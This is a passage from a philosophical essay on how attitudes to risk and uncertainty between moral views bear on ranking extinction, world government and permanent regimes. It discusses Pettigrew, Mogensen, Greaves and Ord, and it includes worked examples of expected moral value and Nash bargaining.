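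The same thing can happen with world orders. If the singleton's risk of tyranny is 9.5 per cent instead of 10, its expected value is 81, but with p² it is worth 63.8, slightly less than the multipolar world's 64. Now suppose distant civilizations are equally likely to have a total welfare of 1,000 or −1,000, whichever order we choose. With p², the singleton is then worth −427.6 and the multipolar world −428, so the singleton is better. Both options are now very risky, so the difference in risk between them matters less and the singleton's higher expected value decides the ranking. But it is odd that a choice of government should depend on aliens we can never affect, and bounded theories of value had a similar problem.

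### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew goes further and argues that even people who don't mind risk may have to act as if they did. He describes a climber leading seven others up a mountain, all roped together. Five of the eight would accept a risk of serious injury to reach the summit, but three would rather go down, and the leader must decide without consulting the others. Pettigrew thinks she should take the group down. He concludes that when our choices might harm other people, we should pool their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious. Since most people are cautious, the pooled attitude might favour extinction.

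Many people would share Pettigrew's intuition about the climb, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious dangers without their consent would explain it more naturally. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who consents, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. They claim only that common intuitions give little support to favouring the cautious, not that the duty exists.

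Pooling attitudes to risk is even harder when our choices determine who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her twenties or her thirties. The child born in her twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The child born in her thirties would be certain of a moderately good life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other, because the cautious child would favour the certain outcome and the risk-loving child would favour the gamble.

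A world government could create this problem on purpose by conditioning its citizens to love risk, as Huxley's Controllers conditioned theirs to love their work. The citizens' attitudes would then support having taken the risk of founding the government, but we should hardly count that in its favour.

Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes to risk means considering how each person would judge her own prospects. Someone who might never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she is missing, so we cannot work out her prospects. Pettigrew replies that we owe people a justification only for the attitude to risk we use, not for every choice that follows from it. But combining people's attitudes to risk can permit a choice that everyone affected would reject for herself, and Mogensen thinks no plausible ideal of respect would allow that. If Mogensen is right, a cautious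 person may still use her own attitude to risk to judge humanity's future, but others have no duty to share it.

### Uncertainty about the moral views themselves

People can also be unsure which moral view is correct. One method treats moral views like possible states of the world. It multiplies the score each view gives an outcome by one's credence in that view (how probable one thinks it is), then adds the results. Suppose extinction scores 0 on every view. Someone has 80 per cent credence in a view that scores a permanent regime at +1 and 20 per cent credence in a view that scores it at −10. The regime's expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so she should rank it below extinction, although she thinks the regime is probably better.

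This calculation assumes that a point on one view is worth the same as a point on the other. If we rescaled the second view so that the regime scored −1 instead of −10, the expected score would be +0.6. We can compare scores within each view, but neither view includes a rate for converting its points into the other's. A common unit is easiest to find where two views agree about something, as the total view and person-affecting views may agree about the welfare of people already alive. It is much harder to find one for a view that adds up welfare and a view that gives liberty absolute priority.

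We could instead give every view the same distance between its best and worst options. If extinction and the regime are the only options, the scores become 0 and +1 on the first view and 0 and −1 on the second, so the regime gets 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. But suppose a free future is also possible, and the first view scores it at 10 and the second at 2. Before rescaling, the distances are now 10 and 12, so the regime gets 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.83, or about −0.09. Adding the free future has moved the regime from above extinction to below it.

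Even with a common scale, some views can dominate the result. In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) find that as more lives are at stake, comparing options by expected moral value increasingly favours those that are best on the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views are probably wrong.

For example, on a person-affecting view that counts only people alive at the takeover, the regime with a resentful founding generation and contented successors is worse than a war that kills everyone by 3.2 × 10¹⁰ units. On the total view, its later generations make it better than the war by about 4 × 10¹⁵ units over a million years. If these are the only two views and they share a unit, weighting them by credence ranks the regime above the war whenever one's credence in the total view is above about one in 125,000. If the regime lasted ten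 times as long, the threshold would fall to about one in 1.25 million. This resembles the fanaticism that a ceiling on value prevents, except that the choice is determined by a tiny credence in a moral view rather than a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

The total and critical-level views can also produce different rankings. The successors live at +0.5, so if we subtract a critical level of 0.6, each year of their lives counts as −0.1 and the regime is far worse than extinction. On suffering-focused views that add up misery across lives, the total misery grows with the population too, so a large population does not make it negligible either.

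### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) suggested a different method, which he and Ord had been developing. We imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and we do what they decide. Delegates with 1 per cent of the seats can't take over the parliament by claiming that astronomical numbers of lives are at stake. Bostrom described the model as a metaphor that left much undetermined.

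*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea with proportional chances voting, under which an option with a fifth of the votes has a one in five chance of winning. Since any side might lose, each has a reason to seek a compromise first.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) study the proposal using bargaining theory in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. One standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, takes each party's gain compared with having no agreement, raises it to the power of that party's bargaining weight, and chooses the option with the highest product of the results. Here the parties are moral views, and each view's weight is our credence in it.

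Suppose someone has 80 per cent credence in the total view and 20 per cent in a suffering-focused view.

| Option | Gain on the total view | Gain on the suffering-focused view | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World authority with unlimited powers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No world authority | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| World authority whose powers expire and which may not run prison camps | 9 | 8 | 9⁰·⁸ × 8⁰·² ≈ 8.8 |

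The compromise wins, and it would still win if we multiplied every gain on the suffering-focused view by a thousand, because all the products would grow in the same proportion. We therefore don't need a conversion rate between the views. But the result depends on what we think would happen without an agreement, which the model does not determine.

Bargaining works best when there are several things to trade, so that each view can concede what matters less to it. If the authority's powers expire, little is lost on the total view and a great deal is gained on the suffering-focused view. But if the only options are extinction and a permanent regime, there is nothing to trade, and bargaining can't account for the possibility that far more is at stake on one view than on the other. Expected moral value can account for that possibility, but only if the two views can be measured on a common scale.
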